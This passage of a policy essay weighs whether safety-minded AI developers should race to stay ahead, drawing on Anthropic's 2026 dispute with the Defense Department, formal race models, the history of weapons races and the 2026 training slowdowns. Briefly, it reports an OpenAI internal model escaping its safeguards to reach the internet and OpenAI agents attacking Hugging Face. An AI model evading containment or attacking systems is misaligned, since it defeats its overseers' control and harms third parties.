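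Rivals might still act, whether or not the threat had ever deterred anyone. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack other American interests or disrupt the American AI projects. A government that wants a large lead for safety has to take this risk into account.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

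Some people want careful developers to lead in AI partly so those developers can influence how governments use it. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on military use and lost most of its military business.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but in the fall of 2025 the department asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

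Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. The department argued that the law and elected officials should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Both concerns are serious. A private company answers to fewer people than a government does, but requiring the military's uses of AI to be lawful is a weak limit where legislators haven't yet written the law.

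Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept the new terms within three days, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can force companies to serve national defense. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

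Two courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the response was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and struck down a designation made under one of two laws. She also confirmed that the department may choose its own suppliers. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority feared that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

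A model trained to refuse some tasks could refuse at a bad moment, even if its developer could not interfere. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. The risk of refusal is therefore a reason to be cautious about all such models, and does not explain well why one company should be excluded.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the government. Until it does, the Department of War can keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

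OpenAI and xAI took over much of the classified work, and Google also expanded its business with the department. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models "a lot better" than Anthropic's. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the Palantir technology chief's view that the change had no operational impact. Neither is neutral, since Michael was a party to the dispute and Palantir sells Maven. Michael also said that Maven had switched months earlier, but Claude was still analyzing data in the last week of September, according to BBC sources cited in *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026).

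Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", so the new suppliers had to accept the wording that Anthropic had refused, whatever other assurances they negotiated. Anthropic's two limits had never been very strong, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude.

Mythos's capabilities did keep parts of the government interested in working with Anthropic. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal agencies were asking for the model in June without guidance from the White House. The NSA reportedly used it months after the designation, though parts of the agency lost access later in June when the White House imposed limits. In August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos.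 At that time few models could match its hacking skills, while several could sort intelligence reports about as well as Claude.

A developer's bargaining power therefore depends on how much worse the customer's second choice is, and a small lead gives it almost none. A much bigger lead would have helped Anthropic only up to a point. If the department had been unable to replace Claude, Hegseth could have carried out his other threat and tried to force the company to supply it without the limits.

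## Does trying to stay ahead make the race more dangerous?

Trying to gain or keep a lead can make the race more dangerous because it can make rivals hurry. A developer with a long lead has time to be careful, but in a close, hostile race everyone has a reason to skip precautions. This casts doubt on premise 5 of the capability-gap argument, that staying ahead doesn't create more danger than it prevents.

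### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

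A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it dislikes another team winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. By going just below it, the second team can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). So it undercuts the leader only if

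s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result.

| Lead (Δ) | Dislike of losing (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

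In the model, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 at the same level of hostility removes the danger completely, which supports the case for a long lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that worrying about a race and wanting to restrict China's chips "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about the two countries being equally matched. That fits the table, where the closest race is the most dangerous.

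But reducing hostility from 0.5 to 0.2 removes the danger just as well, without changing the lead. And trying to lengthen the lead may increase hostility. If a leader extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, its safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the rival takes this as a bid for dominance and its hostility, *e*, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety drops to 0.375, below where it started. If the rival also works harder and restores the old gap, the leader's safety drops to 0.25.

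The leader's determination to win adds to the danger. Suppose a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with e = 0.5 on both sides, could bind itself to complete safety even if that meant losing. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 60%. The leader would be no worse off, because a rival's win at a safety level of 0.8 is worth 0.4 to it, the same as its own win at a safety level of 0.4.

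That works only if the second team fears a disaster enough to take no more risk than it needs to. A careless team might choose a safety level of 0.3 whatever anyone else did. The leader could have beaten that team with a safety level just under 0.5, so stepping aside would raise the chance of disaster from about 50% to 70%. In this model, the case for staying ahead depends heavily on premise 3, that the others are more dangerous.

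### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and every team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
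|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks, since it may be far ahead or far behind. If it learns that a rival is close, it has good reason to take them. More information can therefore make a race more dangerous, although this partly depends on how hostile the teams are. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is lower when both teams know everything (42%) than when each knows only its own capability (56%).

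Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first against many others than against one.

A safety-minded company that enters a race to improve it also adds a competitor. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain market size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some of the cases they study. But in *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that a firm may hold back its product to learn from its rivals' mistakes.

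### Luck and frustrated followers

The team with the higher score always wins in Armstrong's model, which makes cutting corners more useful than it is in real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × k)),

where *m* is how decisive the race is. With an advantage of 0.1, the state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's choice becomes Δ/e again. When luck matters more, a state gains less by dropping precautions, so both sides usually take more care.

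Luck also changes the result about information. In the paper's main example, which has two very hostile states, the race is safer when the states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, as long as *m* is below about 6. In a more decisive race, knowing each other's capability is more dangerous.

It's unclear how decisive the AI race is. Developers can roughly predict how much a larger training run will improve a model, which points to a high *m*. But a single release often changes the ranking of the leading companies, which suggests that a small advantage doesn't matter much.

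Emery-Xu and his co-authors add two reasons why a careful developer may become less careful in a race. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, each side benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. And a democracy racing an autocracy that worries less about disasters lowers its own safety level in response.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) question whether a longer lead always brings more safety. In their model, two rivals learn over time, and in each period they decide whether to use the technology they have or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are very hostile and the one behind has a fair chance of winning with its inferior technology, it takes the risk of using it right away. If it caught up, it would take fewer risks, because it could get the same performance more safely. If the one behind is too weak to win even by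 taking that risk, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the race is safer with a gap than without one.

In this model, the most dangerous rival is frustrated but capable. A leader modestly ahead of a hostile rival may be worse off than if it were level or far ahead. Export controls could produce that situation if they left China several months behind but with models good enough to gamble on.

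Progress in safety can also increase the total risk of disaster. In one of the model's examples, hostility is fairly low and there is some risk of disaster each time a rival uses its most powerful version. When that risk is above about 20%, both sides hold back. If safety research cuts it to just under 17%, both sides start using their most powerful versions throughout the race, and the total risk rises. The total falls again only if safety improves further. This complicates the claim that careful developers should stay at the front to do safety research, since making a system somewhat safer may lead others to use it too early.

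### Can rivals slow down together?

Armstrong's teams choose once, but real companies can react to one another, which makes information more useful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety work can handle. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety work is a stable outcome, but racing at full speed forever is not. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are stable.

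Both firms would rather keep pace with safety than race together if the yearly risk from racing is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β).

Here α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race, and *g* is the speed of safety progress relative to the firms' top speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety advances half as fast as the firms can, the threshold is 5% a year, which is a lot of risk for everyone else to bear. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about the harm to society.

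Slowing down together is harder if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), both firms keep going until disaster strikes if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop.

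Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing companies would take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

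Both the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race that fast. His results therefore can't show that real companies race this hard, but they are more useful for separating the causes of the added risk. On average, the wish to beat the others accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%. The rest comes from each company bearing only part of the harm it might cause.

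Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every finding at once, because none could get ahead. This is almost the opposite of the capability-gap argument, which treats the spread of knowledge as the danger. But real companies publish late and keep much secret, and anything they published would also reach foreign rivals. Gan's model also leaves out criminals, who would benefit from the same openness.

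### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately, but it also raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

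The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns among 338 players, they found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled in the round after an opponent chose it.

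The effect in the title is less certain. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but in the full analysis the effect of position was only just significant in one version and not significant in another. It also varied with what the player had done in the previous round. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the findings.

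Each player's risks affected only that player, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake would ruin everyone. It does give some support to the idea that people copy a rival's carelessness. If they do, the danger of the race would depend on how carefully the leader behaves as well as on who is leading.

### Racing against a German bomb

All this assumes that competitors have some idea of who is ahead and by how much. Governments have often misjudged this badly, which can be dangerous. In Armstrong's model, with e = 0.5, a team that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe and still win. If both sides wrongly believe that the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an unnecessary 80% chance of disaster.

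Many of the scientists behind the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, joined because they feared that Germany would get one first. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recount that in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. His advisers expected it to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The American project continued, and in 1944 it consumed 0.4% of US economic output.

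Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany's. The way it continued is harder to defend. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on May 8, 1945, and the first test took place on July 16. Edward Teller had warned that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worried until the test was over.

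By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union. A race can outlast the threat that started it, because thousands of people come to have jobs in it and governments find new uses for the result. The project also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

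### The missile gap

In 1960, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the Office of the Historian, forecast that the Soviets would probably have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961. The agencies disagreed. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Air Force had expected 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50.

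The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 40. Even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times too high, and the Air Force's was 50 times too high. The Air Force would operate America's own land-based missiles, so it had the most to gain from a gap. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had the opposite incentive, but their forecasts were closer to the truth.

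The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped to intimidate the United States, which instead built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Belfield and Ruhl argue that this rush hastened the arrival of today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The fear was partly just premature. According to a revised estimate from September 1961, also published by the Office of the Historian, the Soviets had built only a few of their clumsy first missiles so they could concentrate on a better one. American analysts expected them to have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. The Soviet Union would probably have built many missiles anyway, so nobody can say how many were a response to American missiles.

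AI companies and governments could make a similar mistake, because better algorithms and unreleased models are easy to hide. A company can also exaggerate what it has built to attract investors or frighten competitors.

### When a rival exploited restraint

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence for the other side of the argument. President Nixon ended America's offensive program in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its work. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people, some in closed cities left off most maps. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

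The Convention had no inspections, and one of its sponsors cheated on a huge scale for nearly twenty years, which counts against the claim that rivals will respect a promise to stop. AI training may be just as hard to inspect, at least when a developer uses an ordinary data center.

Yet the United States doesn't seem to have lost much by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from its germs. The people known to have died were Soviet citizens. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, Soviet biologists also said they had put progress ahead of safety because the Americans might catch up, even though the American program had closed.

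A country that gives up one weapon but keeps a strong deterrent takes a smaller risk than one that gives up its only defense. So the biological weapons case is much better evidence that rivals will cheat than that cheating will let them win. AI could be different if it came to matter for nearly every kind of military power at once.

Belfield and Ruhl conclude from the nuclear cases that governments should gather better intelligence before deciding that they are in a race. They don't claim that every rush for a new weapon is a mistake. They chose two cases in which the alarm was false, so their examples can't show how often such alarms are false. The alarm was real in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite about four months before the United States launched its own. The Americans were hurrying to catch up and had a failed launch in between.

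### The "race to the top"

Another of Anthropic's answers to the worry about racing is that a careful company can lead others to be more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

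Amodei says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in.

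The best evidence concerns safety frameworks, in which a company says what dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then add. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says such policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require large developers to publish their own frameworks.

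Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, but governments also pushed companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to do so before a summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But a company can adopt a framework without becoming very careful. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was one of the 16, and two years later it released GLM-5.3, whose safeguards failed in most of the tests by Anthropic's researchers.

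The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well the voluntary measures work over time, and warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Anthropic's own review also lists failures. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed the threshold. The clearest example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could then no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.

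None of this influence required Anthropic to be first. In September 2023, most people in the field considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind still adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz argues that a company can race to the top from second place, and says that Amodei admits this. But the company probably has to be a serious competitor. If its models were outdated, it would attract fewer researchers and customers, and its rivals could say that its precautions were easy to take because it had nothing dangerous to protect.

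Mowshowitz's larger objection is that although Anthropic's safety practices encourage other developers to improve theirs, its advances also push them to build more powerful AI sooner. A Lawfare essay argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they copy so much of what the leader learns. Even without copying, a strong new model shows investors and rivals what is possible.

Whether Anthropic's example has been worth its effect on the pace of the race depends partly on how good its safety practices are. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. Someone who thinks those practices are nearly good enough could reasonably disagree. But a company could keep much of its influence over safety practices while staying a few months behind the leader, so setting an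 example is a weak reason to be first.

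## What happens if a safety-minded developer slows down?

If a safety-minded developer slows down, the next large AI company will probably take its place, though the developer may keep its place if the slowdown is short. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, but only for days or weeks. That was too short to show whether rivals would rush ahead during a long slowdown, so the answer still depends on estimates of how big a developer's lead is and how quickly it would lose that lead by slowing down.

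### A promise to pause, with an exception

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each AI company work out in advance which abilities its safeguards couldn't handle. If a model gained one of those abilities before better safeguards were ready, the company would stop making its models more capable until they were. For example, a company whose model could help people build biological weapons would stop developing similar models until it could protect the weights from theft.

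METR saw the danger that careful companies would slow down while careless ones went as fast as they could, so it suggested an exception. A company could keep going if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

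Those duties keep the exception from becoming an excuse. Any company can say that others would build the same thing anyway, but telling a regulator that its own product poses an immediate risk of catastrophe is much harder. A company that wants to avoid that admission has a reason to finish its safeguards on time.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in the same month, calling it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how the policy's exception grew.

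| Version of Anthropic's policy | What Anthropic would normally do | When it would do something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Stop if its safeguards weren't ready | It might continue in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" rushing toward imminent catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stop if its safeguards weren't ready | It might continue if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
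| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep some modest promises whatever rivals do, and otherwise continue | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its main rivals could show strong safety and it couldn't yet match them |

Anthropic's old policy started from demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if its rivals did less. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) starts from weaker safeguards, and the company adds more if its rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. Anthropic had also promised that its security for more capable models would be strong enough to keep a state from stealing the weights. The new version makes that level of security a recommendation for the whole industry.

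### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, led the rewrite at Anthropic. He argued that the promise to pause had made it harder for the company to be honest about risk. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a danger line, Anthropic might have to stop work at great cost, so everyone had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think his colleagues had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt the pressure himself.

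Karnofsky also thought some of the promised safeguards were unachievable. Anthropic's leaders believed there was a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state spies within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

Even a well-meant pause might not persuade anyone. Anthropic's biology tests had left it unable to show either that its model was safe or that it was dangerous. Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic paused in that situation, politicians would think it deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He believed that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He could imagine future conditions in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he didn't trust anyone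 to write them down correctly in advance.

Uncertainty about danger is his best reason, because it would be a problem even if every rival behaved well. But it is a better argument against a badly chosen trigger than against having a trigger at all. A company could promise to stop for two months whenever it can't show that a new model is safe, and use the time to find out whether it is. That would set the company back much less than an open-ended pause, and the company wouldn't have to prove a danger.

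Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred that it drop the promise openly, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

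They still had several objections. Many people had taken the promise to be binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies and might now weaken theirs. Anthropic could also have made promises that were easy to keep whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, but it mostly assesses that risk itself. Williams and Freund also doubt that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

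The critics' sharpest argument starts from Anthropic's own reasoning that no company can be careful alone without falling behind. If that is true, they argue, the remedy is a law that binds every company, and a company that believes this should campaign hard for one. In February, they thought Anthropic was doing less than its argument required.

Without a binding promise, outsiders have to judge Anthropic by what it does in each case. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had less choice than it seemed.

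### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, announcing a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning on August 18, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused in September because an internal model had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

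OpenAI used the time to change how it contains its models. The company said in November that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Even if all research at OpenAI had stopped during both pauses, the company would have lost only 25 days.

OpenAI made these pauses because its own system had done something alarming, and it started again once it believed it had fixed the problem. The pauses show that a company will stop for eleven days after such a scare, but not that it would stop for a year over a danger that hadn't appeared yet.

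Amodei's September essay called for something broader. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying. He was also worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

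He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did. That measure reduces a company's lead the least of the three, because evaluators can watch a training run without stopping it.

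On November 30, in the sequel, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work such as alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

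### How much did Anthropic's delay slow it down?

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that his group, the AI Futures Project, estimates the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

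Both could be right, because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms, and the chips reserved for pretraining can be used for other work, so much of the lost time may be made up later. Lifland estimates that the delay has the same effect as running the whole company at about 94% of its normal speed for six weeks. But the next model may still reach customers six weeks late, and Anthropic could lose sales as a result.

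Some people doubted that the delay had set Anthropic back. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining several models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic should be able to find out whether the delay changed its plans. Until someone publishes the answer, the movement of 100 people is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up than the timing of a training run is.

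Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. The company would then fully automate that research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Repeated waits can delay the second milestone by more than the length of one wait because each model helps build the next. All these estimated delays are the middle values of very wide ranges.

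### What rivals did

Other companies mostly responded with statements. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, later endorsed Amodei's September essay. On the day its sequel came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems should become.

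OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators, announcing in mid-November that four outside organizations would assess its work from inside the company. But nobody matched the delay, as far as the public record shows. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after both of OpenAI's pauses.

That release isn't evidence of how Chinese companies react when an American company slows down. A developer needs months to plan and train a model, so Moonshot would have begun long before September. Anthropic's delay had lasted only a week by early December, and a rival that decided to take advantage of it might not have a new model ready until spring.

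The 2026 evidence on premise 2, that others will pass or gain on careful developers who slow down, is limited. OpenAI's pauses delayed it by at most a few weeks, which is less than the usual gap between releases, and many other things affect which company is ahead in any given month.

### A lead as a budget

A developer can treat its lead as a budget to spend on caution. If it runs at a fraction *f* of its normal speed for *T* months while its rivals continue as before, it loses

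(1 − f) × T months of lead.

A developer with a six-month lead loses four months of it by working at half speed for eight months. It would lose the same amount by stopping completely for four months, because *f* is then zero.

Followers that depend on the leader's work may slow down too. If they slow by half as much as the leader does, they run at three-quarters speed, and the same eight months cost only two months of lead. More generally, if followers slow by a share *d* of the leader's slowdown, the cost is

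(1 − f) × (1 − d) × T.

In return, the developer gets extra time for safety work before its models reach a dangerous level. At half speed for eight months, it gets four extra months. If its rivals don't slow at all, every month it gains this way costs a month of lead. Whatever delays the rivals, whether dependence on the leader, an agreement or a shortage of chips, adds to the budget:

most extra time without falling behind = lead + rivals' delay.

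Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The table shows how long rivals would have to be delayed for the leader to take a given amount of extra time without falling behind.

| Extra time for safety work | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
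|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None |
| 1 year | 6 months | None |
| 2 years | 1½ years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 4½ years | 4 years |

Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how much extra time safety work needs. If one extra year is enough, the democracies can get nearly all of it by using up their lead, with some help from measures that slow China. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn with high confidence how to make AI far beyond human ability safe, even if AI helps with the research. No lead is that long, so he concludes that a safe slowdown probably needs an agreement with China.

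A single company has a smaller lead to give up than its country does. Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies with their own researchers and plenty of chips, so they wouldn't slow much if Anthropic did. If Anthropic were three months ahead of them, stopping completely for six weeks would halve its lead. If all American developers slowed down together, the lead that matters would be their longer one over foreign rivals. This is a good reason for Amodei to ask for rules that bind everyone.

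A safety-minded developer shouldn't plan to use up its whole lead by slowing down, because it can't know exactly how large that lead is. Its rivals may have built systems they haven't released. If it believes it is six months ahead but might be only three, it can safely give up only three months. Using up the whole lead would also leave it in a close race, which most race models treat as dangerous.

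### Who takes the place of a developer that stops?

If a leading developer stopped, its customers and many of its researchers would move to the next large company. Criminal groups can't build leading models themselves, so they might even be slightly worse off with one fewer strong developer to copy or steal from.

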